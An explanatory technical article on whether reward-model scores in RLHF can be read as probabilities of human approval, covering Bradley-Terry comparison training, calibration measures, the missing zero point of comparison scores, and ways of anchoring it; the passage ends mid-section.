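# Reward model scores as probabilities of human approval

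## What is a reward score, and what would make it a probability?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the score, meant to predict how people would judge the response. Chatbot developers use reward models because training a language model requires far more judgements than people could supply. People judge a sample of responses, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then use its scores in place of human judgements to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

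In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed hired labellers two short summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. They fitted a reward model to the choices and then trained a language model to write summaries that scored highly. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

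In reinforcement learning, the language model that writes the responses is called the policy. The base policy is the same model before anyone optimises it against the score.

A raw score has no unit. One summary might get 3.1 and another −0.4, and those scores are enough to rank them. Several methods also treat the score, or some function of it, as an approval probability, meaning the chance that a person drawn from a stated group would judge the response acceptable. For example, a system that withholds any answer with less than a 90% chance of approval needs its probability estimates to be accurate. Whether they can be accurate depends first on what the scorer learned to predict, and there are four common kinds of scorer.

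### Scores learned from comparisons

The most common reward model learns from pairs. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. The labels, though, concern two responses at a time, so something has to connect a choice between two responses with a score for each. That something is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 statistics about paired comparisons. If responses $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, then

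$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \quad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one response scores 5 and the other 3, the difference is 2 and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick the first response about 88% of the time. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%.

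Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the labeller picked the response with the score of 5, and 2.13 if they picked the other. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, so training pushes the scores apart only as far as the labellers' agreement warrants.

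This training aims at the probability that one response beats another. Scores of 105 and 103 would give the same 88% as any other pair two points apart because, as Lambert points out, only differences enter the formula. Training therefore doesn't fix what a score of zero means. Stiennon and colleagues chose the zero point by convention, shifting their scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

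### Scores learned from approve/reject labels

Other reward models learn from judgments of single responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a user will attach a heart emoji to a response from Meta's chatbot. Similarly, *WildReward* (2026) learns from users' reactions in ordinary conversations. It uses a regression on ordered grades, and the resulting probabilities serve directly as scores. Outcome reward models, common in mathematics, have the same form, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the labels.

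The usual loss here is cross-entropy. If the model outputs $v$, the loss is $-\log v$ for an approved response and $-\log(1-v)$ for a rejected one. Take a response that 70% of people approve. The average loss over many people is

$$-0.7\log v - 0.3\log(1-v).$$

The average loss is 0.693 for an output of 0.5, 0.765 for 0.9, and 0.611 for 0.7, the true approval rate, where it is lowest. Setting the derivative to zero confirms that the best output always equals the true approval rate. A loss with this property is called proper, and squared error is also proper. Training this way therefore moves the model's output toward the probability of approval, without comparing the response to a second one.

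Training a model to predict correct probabilities does not ensure that it will. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that the guarantee covers the best of all possible predictors, whereas real training searches a limited family of them. In one of their examples, logistic regression, a simple model trained with cross-entropy, ends up with badly wrong probabilities even though its family contains a constant predictor whose probabilities are right. They are more hopeful about large modern networks, at least on data like the training data. A deep network has the capacity to learn any simple correction of its outputs that would noticeably lower the loss, and long training has probably found it already.

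The score is also a probability under the training data, where hearts may be more or less common than in real use. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues sensibly raised the share to 10% in their million training examples to give the model enough positives to learn from. Training with cross-entropy therefore fits the model to the chance of a heart in data where hearts are a hundred times as common. Assuming the enrichment changed nothing else, the predicted odds are too high by a factor of about 111, and an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of roughly 0.9%. The scores were still useful. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Multiplying every prediction by a hundred would leave that correlation unchanged, so it is good evidence that the scores rank the versions correctly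 but not that they are accurate as probabilities.

### Process reward models and LLM judges

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the finished response. People often read its score as the chance that the solution will end correctly, but the labels do not always support that reading. In the version Lambert describes, annotators mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a correct step does not always lead to a correct answer. Other developers label a step by having a language model continue from it many times and counting how often the final answer is right. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) treats the score as this chance of success, but points out that the chance depends on which language model continues the solution, and the process reward model does not receive that information. A strong model and a weak one can therefore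 get the same score at the same step, even when their chances of success are quite different.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate responses, so it needs no special output layer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes judges whose answer probabilities serve as the score from judges that write a critique. With the first kind, one asks "is this answer correct?" and uses the probability the model puts on "yes". Strictly, this is the probability of a word, although it looks like an approval probability because it lies between 0 and 1. A judge can also write out a percentage. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to state the probability that the second of two responses is better, and uses proper scoring rules as the training reward so that honest percentages earn the highest reward on average.

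Developers are increasingly using judges instead of the older kinds of reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The policy itself now grades responses to these tasks, using written criteria. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) identifies Kimi K2 and K3 as other models that learn from such judges, and reports that none of these developers says whether the judge's scores are accurate when read as probabilities.

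### Calibration

Holding up as a probability has an exact meaning. Let $Z$ be the predicted probability and let $Y$ be 1 if the person approves and 0 if not. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if

$$E[Y \mid Z] = Z,$$

that is, if among all the responses that get a prediction of 0.8, people approve 80%, and likewise for every other value. No single response can show whether this holds, since a person either approves of it or does not. One has to collect many cases and compare.

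Here are ten invented responses, grouped by the probability that a reward model gave them.

| Predicted probability | Responses | Approved | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of responses in each group:

$$0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.10.$$

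Scorers rarely output the same number twice, so researchers sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the approval rate there. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) mentions a weakness of binning: opposite errors inside a bin cancel. Suppose a wider bin covers scores from 0.6 to 0.8. Half the responses in it get 0.62 and people approve 78% of them, while the other half get 0.78 and people approve 62%. The average prediction and the approval rate are both 0.70, so the bin contributes no error, even though people approve the higher-scored responses less often.

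The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so it needs no bins. An approved response with a prediction of 0.9 contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$, and a rejected response with the same prediction contributes 0.81. The total over the ten responses is 2.12, which gives a Brier score of 0.212. Lower is better. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated predictor, because outcomes are uncertain and even a correct probability of 0.75 differs from each actual outcome, which is either 0 or 1.

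Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, splits the Brier score into reliability, minus resolution, plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between predictions and frequencies, here 0.012. Resolution measures how far the groups' approval rates spread around the overall rate of 50%, here 0.050. Uncertainty is the score from always predicting the overall rate, here 0.250. The Brier score is therefore $0.012 - 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.212$. It penalises wrong probabilities and rewards telling good responses from bad ones.

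### Ranking is a separate matter

Researchers measure ranking alone with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* explains what it means for patients. Applied to responses, it is the chance that a randomly chosen approved response scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten responses form 25 pairs of one approved and one rejected response. Counting ties as half, the scorer ranks 18.5 of these pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.74.

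Replacing every prediction $p$ with $(1+p)/2$ changes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, which keeps the responses in the same order but makes the probabilities much worse. One can also ignore the scorer and predict the overall approval rate, 0.5, every time, or keep the scorer and replace its three outputs with the frequencies in the table.

| Predictions for the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
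|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.212 | 0.74 |
| Inflated: 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.283 | 0.74 |
| Constant: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.74 |

Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the scores doesn't change the AUROC, but it can change the ECE almost arbitrarily. A good ranking score on a benchmark, which is what developers most often report for reward models, therefore doesn't show whether the model is calibrated. Conversely, the constant predictor has a perfect ECE but cannot rank anything. This is why Agnihotri and Kapoor report the ECE but never use it to choose between two scorers, relying instead on the Brier score and a similar logarithmic measure.

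The last row illustrates a theorem. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as turning every 0.9 into 0.75, would lower its expected loss under a strictly proper loss like the squared error. The original scorer fails the test on these ten cases because the corrected one has a lower Brier score. (With ten responses, of course, most of such a gap could be luck.)

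Calibration also describes only averages. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of days. It rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, so the forecasts are calibrated if the two kinds are equally common. Similarly, a reward model might give 0.8 both to answers about cooking, which people approve 90% of the time, and to answers about law, which they approve 70% of the time. That score is right on average if there are equal numbers of each, but too high if there are more answers about law, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

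### Choosing and training with scores

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N. The policy writes N responses to the prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so comparison scores with no meaningful zero are sufficient, and, as Park and colleagues note, best-of-N works just as well with the inflated predictions as with the corrected ones. The method can also be used in training. Han and colleagues drew four responses per prompt, kept the best, and updated the policy on it. Calibration starts to matter when someone has to judge, for example, whether the winning response is good enough to send or whether drawing another four would be worthwhile.

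Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely in the first place. Left to itself the process can drift towards strange text that happens to score well, and the usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the base policy. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

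where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ the base policy and $\beta$ the price of departure. Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and hence the name KL-regularised objective. Stiennon and colleagues wanted two things from it: to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep its responses close to those the reward model had seen in training.

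The policy that maximises this objective generates each response with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a score advantage of 2 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by $e^2$, about 7.4; with $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 55. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the policy, but rescaling them does. Unlike best-of-N, training therefore depends on the size of score differences.

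In the special case where $\beta = 1$ and the score is the logarithm of a true approval probability, the formula makes the optimal policy proportional to the base policy times the probability of approval. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of the base policy's responses given that the person approved. Agnihotri and Kapoor give this as one reason to want a calibrated reward. Miscalibration breaks this match even when the ranking is perfect. If the base policy writes two responses equally often and their approval probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the trained policy should favour the first by 4.5 to 1. With the inflated estimates of 0.95 and 0.60, it favours the first by only about 1.6 to 1.

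### What the probability reading needs

No one can check a claimed probability of 0.8 until the event is defined: which people judge, what question they answer, and what counts as approval. A missing heart on a chatbot's message is not the same event as disapproval. Han and colleagues noticed that P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to entirely appropriate refusals, because people seldom give a refusal a heart. "This response beats that one" and "this step is valid" are also different events from "a person would find this response acceptable".

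Once the event is defined, the predictions have to be calibrated on fresh judgements of responses like those in the training set. Researchers can test this with a held-out sample and the measures above.

The scores also have to be calibrated on the responses the policy produces once the score influences its output. The cooking and law example shows that a change in the mix alone can undo calibration, and both best-of-N and reinforcement learning deliberately shift the mix towards high-scoring responses. Agnihotri and Kapoor's definition requires, for example, that about 80% of the responses with a reward of 0.8 be correct, and that this remain true as the policy changes. They found no earlier work that had measured calibration on a policy's own responses during training.

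## Can scores learned from comparisons say that a response is acceptable?

A labeller's choice between two responses to a prompt doesn't show whether either is good. Preferring a summary with one factual error to one with three produces the same kind of label as choosing between two excellent summaries. A reward model that learns from such labels therefore has no zero point (a score above which a response counts as acceptable), and more labels of the same kind will not supply one.

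### Comparisons fix only differences

The proof is short. Take any reward model $r$ and add an amount $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + C(x) - r(x,y_2) - C(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference. Each choice in the data therefore has the same probability under both reward models, and their training losses are equal. Statisticians call $C(x)$ non-identifiable because no dataset of this kind, however large, can provide evidence for one value over another.

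The sigmoid of a raw score is therefore arbitrary. Suppose two answers to a prompt score 5 and 3. Each row of the table adds a different constant to both scores.

| Constant added | Scores | Chance the first is preferred | Sigmoid of the first | Sigmoid of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| −4 | 1 and −1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| −8 | −3 and −5 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

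The scores in all three rows predict the same human choices, but anyone who read the sigmoid of a score as an approval probability would send the first answer in the top row and withhold it in the bottom row. Shifting all the scores by a single constant, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their summaries, sets the average score but leaves $C(x)$ undetermined for each prompt.

Finer grades of preference don't show whether a response is acceptable either. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" by learning cut-points on the score difference. One terrible response can still be significantly better than another, and $C(x)$ still cancels in the difference.

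Comparisons across prompts would help in part. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for asking labellers whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, because such pairs tend to differ more in quality, which can make the labels more consistent. The predictions would then depend on $C(x_1) - C(x_2)$, so the labels would constrain the scores for different prompts relative to each other. Adding the same constant to every score would still leave the predictions unchanged. This doesn't matter to Sun and colleagues, who use the scores only to choose the best response.

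Every trained reward model adds some offset to the scores for each prompt, and the offsets can be large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses, the share was 34% to 64% for six open reward models and about zero for the human ratings. But three of the six models had learned from ratings instead of comparisons, so the lack of a zero point in comparisons can't be the whole explanation.

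### Defining "good" as better than a reference

If only differences between scores have meaning, one can define "good" as a difference. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses such a definition to derive, in four steps, which function of a comparison score a developer should maximise in training.

Wang and colleagues first state the goal that the trained policy should write what the base policy $\pi_0$ would write, given that the response is good. If $G = 1$ means that the response is good, Bayes' rule makes this target proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, p(G=1 \mid x,y)$. They also raise the second factor to the power $1/\beta$, so the developer can choose how strongly to favour good responses.

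Second, KL-regularised training on a utility $u$ leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$, called an exponential tilt of the base policy $\pi_0$.

Third, they match the two expressions. They agree if $e^{u/\beta} = p(G=1 \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$, and hence if

$$u(x,y) = \log p(G=1 \mid x,y).$$

Fourth, they need that probability. A model trained with cross-entropy on approve/reject labels would supply it as $\sigma(r)$, but with a comparison score $\sigma(r)$ depends on the arbitrary $C(x)$. Wang and colleagues therefore pick a reference response for each prompt and call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to the reference. With $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ as the reference's score, the Bradley-Terry model gives this event the probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, in which $C(x)$ cancels. The utility is

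$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers and the reward model has learned the score differences correctly, the sigmoid of a response's score minus the reference score is the probability that a labeller would prefer that response to one with the reference score. The choice of reference also affects training. When the reference score was fixed at zero for every prompt, training with the same function gave worse results than training with the raw score.

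The transformation shrinks the reward for improving a response that already beats the reference. If two responses would beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999, their raw scores are $\log 99 \approx 4.60$ and $\log 999 \approx 6.91$ above the reference's. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores therefore multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by $e^{2.31}$, about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by $0.999/0.99$, about 1.01. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between two such responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart. With a weaker KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09.

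Well below the reference the two rewards behave alike. For responses that would beat the reference with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, the raw score gives a factor of 11 and the transformed score a factor of 10. The transformation therefore shifts the pressure of training towards poor responses. (It also offers a way to combine several rewards, by adding up the logarithms.)

### Better than what?

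The derivation works with any reference, so the choice of reference determines what "good" means. Wang and colleagues want a reference that is good, that the policy can reach, and near which the reward model's predictions are meaningful. For helpfulness, their default is the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores on the prompt. To estimate it, they sample 64 responses to each prompt, train one model to predict the mean score and another to predict the standard deviation, and calculate the percentile by assuming the scores follow a normal distribution.

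If the base policy can't handle a prompt, no reference can be both good and something the policy is likely to write. Suppose the scores on each of two prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reference is the 85th percentile, which is 1.04 above the mean. An average response gets $\sigma(-1.04) = 0.26$, and a response two points above the mean gets $\sigma(0.96) = 0.72$. These numbers are the same for a pancake recipe, where people would approve of nearly everything the base policy writes, and for a proof that it gets wrong every time. A system that sends only responses above 0.7 would withhold an average recipe that people would approve of and send the most convincing wrong proofs.

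A relative standard does little harm in training and is arguably an advantage there, because the policy has something to improve on every prompt. But a score based on a relative standard is not the probability that a human would approve of the response.

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference, so the standard doesn't drop when the policy gets worse. But a response exactly as harmless as the refusal scores 0.5, although people would presumably accept it as harmless nearly every time. Beating the reference would be the same as being acceptable only if the reference lay on the border between acceptable and unacceptable, and comparisons alone don't show where that border is.

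Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much worse selection across prompts becomes when each response is scored relative to others for the same prompt. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest reward model scores. With raw scores, the selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, written by two small language models. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across all six reward models, as the selection shifted from prompts with good responses to prompts with poor ones.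 Applying a log-sigmoid to the adjusted scores would not have changed the selection, because it preserves their order.

The offset that comparison training leaves free was therefore informative on this dataset. The same network scores every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to some prompts probably carries over to others. Training does not ensure this, though, because the comparison loss does not correct wrong offsets. On HelpSteer2, the offsets varied a great deal where the human ratings did not.

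### A percentile is not an approval probability

Some papers call a relative quantity of this kind "calibrated". *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the calibrated reward of a response as the chance that it outscores a random response from the base policy to the same prompt, with ties counting as half. This percentile lies between 0 and 1, and neither $C(x)$ nor any strictly increasing transformation of the scores affects it. Balashankar and colleagues want to maximise how often the trained policy beats the base policy, and the percentile is the right quantity for that.

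The percentile of a response's score among the base policy's responses to the same prompt has no fixed relation to approval. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, for any base policy and reward model, so they always average 0.5. Calibrated approval probabilities average to the approval rate, so the percentiles can match them on a prompt only if people approve of exactly half of the base policy's responses to it.

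Percentiles can also exaggerate tiny differences. If a hundred nearly identical responses have scores from 2.00 to 2.10, the highest-scoring one is near the 100th percentile, although the Bradley-Terry model predicts that labellers would prefer it to the lowest-scoring one only 52% of the time.

Balashankar and colleagues call reward models "typically miscalibrated" because the scores often differ from their ranks among responses to the same prompt. They drew 100 base-policy responses to each of 10 random prompts from a helpfulness dataset, scored them with a reward model trained on comparisons, and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points lay far from the line where score equals rank, and the distance varied by prompt. No person judged these responses. A reward model with perfect approval probabilities would fail the same test on any prompt where people approve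 of nearly every response, because its scores would bunch near 1 while the ranks would still span the full range.

### Letting labellers reject everything

One way to get a real zero point is to add an answer to the comparison: none of these is acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, take the idea from economists' models of choice, where it is known as an outside option. The labeller sees $J$ responses and either picks the best or rejects them all. Rejection has a score of zero, and the chance of picking response $i$ is

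$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, the weight of rejection. When there is only one response, the formula reduces to $\sigma(R)$, the probability that the labeller accepts it.

When labellers have an outside option, which lets them reject both answers, adding a constant to both answers' scores changes the predicted choices. The three pairs of scores in the first table fit ordinary comparisons equally well, but they predict that labellers will reject both answers 0.6%, 24% and 95% of the time, so counting the rejections shows which pair is right.

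The formula makes a strong assumption called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the relative odds of two options don't depend on which other options are available. Suppose labellers reject an answer half the time when they see it alone, so that $R = 0$. If they saw two nearly identical copies, they would presumably still reject both half the time, but the formula predicts one third. Fitting a reward model to such pairs would lower $R$ to −0.69, giving a single answer an acceptance probability of 0.33 instead of 0.5. This is a practical concern because responses from the same policy are often alike. Rho and Lee consider the assumption a tolerable approximation here, but accept that similar options would call for a richer model.

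Training on larger sets of responses can cause more serious errors. In a simulation in *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a standard reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. When trained on sets of four, it did so less than half the time and tended to give higher scores to GPT-3.5's responses, although most of the simulated labellers preferred GPT-4's.

Developers also have to keep rejections at their natural frequency. If labellers reject everything in 10% of cases and a developer duplicates those cases until they make up half the data, every score falls by $\log 9$, about 2.2. A response with a 90% probability of acceptance then appears to have a 50% probability. Discarding the rejections is worse, because the remaining data can't determine the zero point. Rho and Lee point out that this happened with *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset whose labellers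 could answer that neither response was valid. Its creators removed those cases when cleaning the data. If the policy is so good that labellers hardly ever reject, even a large dataset contains little information about the border between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

The wording of the option to reject both responses determines where zero falls. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reserve "neither response is valid" for "egregious issues". If both responses could be improved but follow the prompt without a critical error, labellers have to state a preference. A zero point learned from these labels would separate usable responses from useless ones, so it would set a much lower standard than approval.

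There is little evidence for the method so far. Rho and Lee, who use the acceptance score to decide when to stop drawing new responses, tested it on movie reviews with a sentiment classifier in place of people. They generated the choices by adding random noise to the classifier's scores, using exactly the kind of noise that the formula assumes. Their results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not whether people's choices satisfy them.

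### Labelling one response at a time

The other way is to ask raters about each response by itself. Training with cross-entropy then moves $\sigma(r)$ towards the true approval rate, so adding a constant to a correct $r$ increases the loss. Squared error on ratings fixes the zero point in the same way.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the effect of this anchor separately. The squared error on a group of responses to one prompt splits into errors in the differences between the responses and the error in the group's average. They trained some models on both parts and others on the differences alone, with everything else equal. For models with 1.7 billion parameters, adding the averages raised the mean rating of the responses selected across prompts by 0.118 points on the 0 to 4 scale. It also slightly lowered accuracy within prompts, from 76.1% to 75.3%, so a benchmark that tests only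 rankings within a prompt would have favoured the models without an anchor.

Labels can have more than two grades. In the standard model for ordered grades, which Afsharrad and colleagues describe before adapting it to comparisons, a response with score $s$ receives grade $k$ or lower with probability $\sigma(\zeta_k - s)$. The cut-points $\zeta_k$ are the same for all prompts, so adding an offset to the scores for one prompt changes the predictions. If grade 3 or higher counts as approval, the approval probability is $1 - \sigma(\zeta_2 - s)$.

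*WildReward* adds up the probabilities of exceeding each grade to get an expected grade between 1 and 4, which doesn't determine how many users approve of a response. Suppose grades 3 and 4 count as approval. If one response gets grade 2 from 75% of users and grade 4 from the rest, while another gets grade 3 from 75% and grade 1 from the rest, both have an expected grade of 2.5, but 25% of users approve of the first and 75% of the second. In some tasks, having more than two grades adds little. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask research questions, over 85% of the ratings on a five-point scale were 1 or 5.

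Labels on single responses can also supplement comparisons. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers which of two responses was more harmful and, separately, whether each was safe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a cost model on both kinds of label, with positive costs for unsafe responses. Mathematically, each safety label acts as a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is zero, on the border between safe and unsafe. This imaginary response provides the reference that Wang and colleagues' definition lacks, without anyone having to write it.

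However, the two kinds of label can push a score in opposite directions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a toy example in which workers label two responses safe but consistently judge the second more harmful. The first response's cost is fixed at −0.9. With five responses per prompt, there are two comparisons for every safety label, and the loss is lowest when the second response has a cost of about +0.1, which classifies it as unsafe. This result depends partly on the fixed cost, since a model free to lower both costs could satisfy all the labels. But a real model can't separate every case perfectly, and the example shows why a loss that mixes comparisons with safety labels lacks the guarantee of a proper loss on the safety labels alone.

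The main drawback of labeling responses one at a time is that people have to keep a standard in mind. For *Elephant in the Room* (2024), three postgraduates scored responses against written criteria, but their standards differed enough that the researchers had them recheck all their scores at the end.

Labels from ordinary use avoid the expense of hiring annotators but are sparse and lopsided. In the conversations behind *WildReward*, about 82% of users' follow-up messages contained no feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The developers searched the neutral cases for hidden approval and discarded the rest, so the scores describe responses that drew a reaction. Some users also complained about justified refusals. The developers corrected only 572 such labels out of about 186,000, but this raised the share of test pairs in which the smaller of their two models chose the appropriate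 refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%.

### The zero point can move

Both anchors depend on what people find acceptable, which changes over time. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, has long offered a button for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, and it persisted after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

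Visitors' relative judgements thus stayed the same while their standard rose. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Under Rho and Lee's formula, lowering every score by 0.5 would have roughly the same effect, and would reduce an acceptance probability of 0.80 to about 0.71. A reward model trained on the earlier votes would still rank responses well, but its probabilities would be out of date.

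Chen and colleagues also partly corrected for the drift. Because it was much the same for all models, they estimated it from the votes on other models' pairs and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Developers who want to keep a zero point up to date could likewise ask labellers to rejudge a fixed set of old responses regularly.

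## Whose approval does the probability describe?

Even when a reward model has a sound zero point, an approval probability of 0.7 can describe quite different situations. For example, a chatbot might draft a tenant's letter to a landlord. The letter may be blunt, so that 70% of tenants like it and 30% want something politer. It may be borderline, so that any tenant would approve it on seven readings out of ten, depending on mood and attention. Or it may cite a notice period that is either right or wrong. Everyone who checked the law would then reach the same verdict, and the 0.7 reflects only the model's uncertainty about what that verdict would be.

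If tastes differ, the chatbot should ask this tenant which tone to use. If every reader wavers, asking about tone won't help, and the letter needs a better draft. If the notice period is in doubt, someone should look it up. A company that sends the letter to 10,000 tenants can expect about 3,000 of them to be dissatisfied if tastes differ or readers waver, but if the notice period is in doubt, there is a 30% chance that all 10,000 letters are wrong.

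| Source of the 0.7 | Ten people judge once each | One person judges ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes differ | About seven approve | Approves every time or never |
| Readers waver | About seven approve | Approves about seven times |
| A checkable fact is in doubt | All approve or none do | Approves every time or never |

Most preference data can't show whether annotators have different tastes or each waver between answers. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for datasets with one forced choice per anonymous annotator. An even split in the votes could come from two camps with fixed, opposing preferences, from people who each choose at random, or from people who have no preference but must pick something.

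Asking the same annotators again helps distinguish stable differences between people from inconsistency in each person's answers. If 70% of people always prefer response A and 30% always prefer B, two different people disagree 42% of the time, while one person asked twice never does. If everyone picks A with a probability of 0.7 each time, both rates are 42%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures the stable differences between people, provided that repeated answers are independent. People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. Identifying cases where annotators choose a response despite having no preference requires a "no preference" button.

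In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. People who independently picked their usual favourite 80% of the time on each occasion would also repeat their choice 68% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", but people seem to waver too often to ignore.

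### How confident can a calibrated model be?

In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data and 66.9% on pairs of news summaries.

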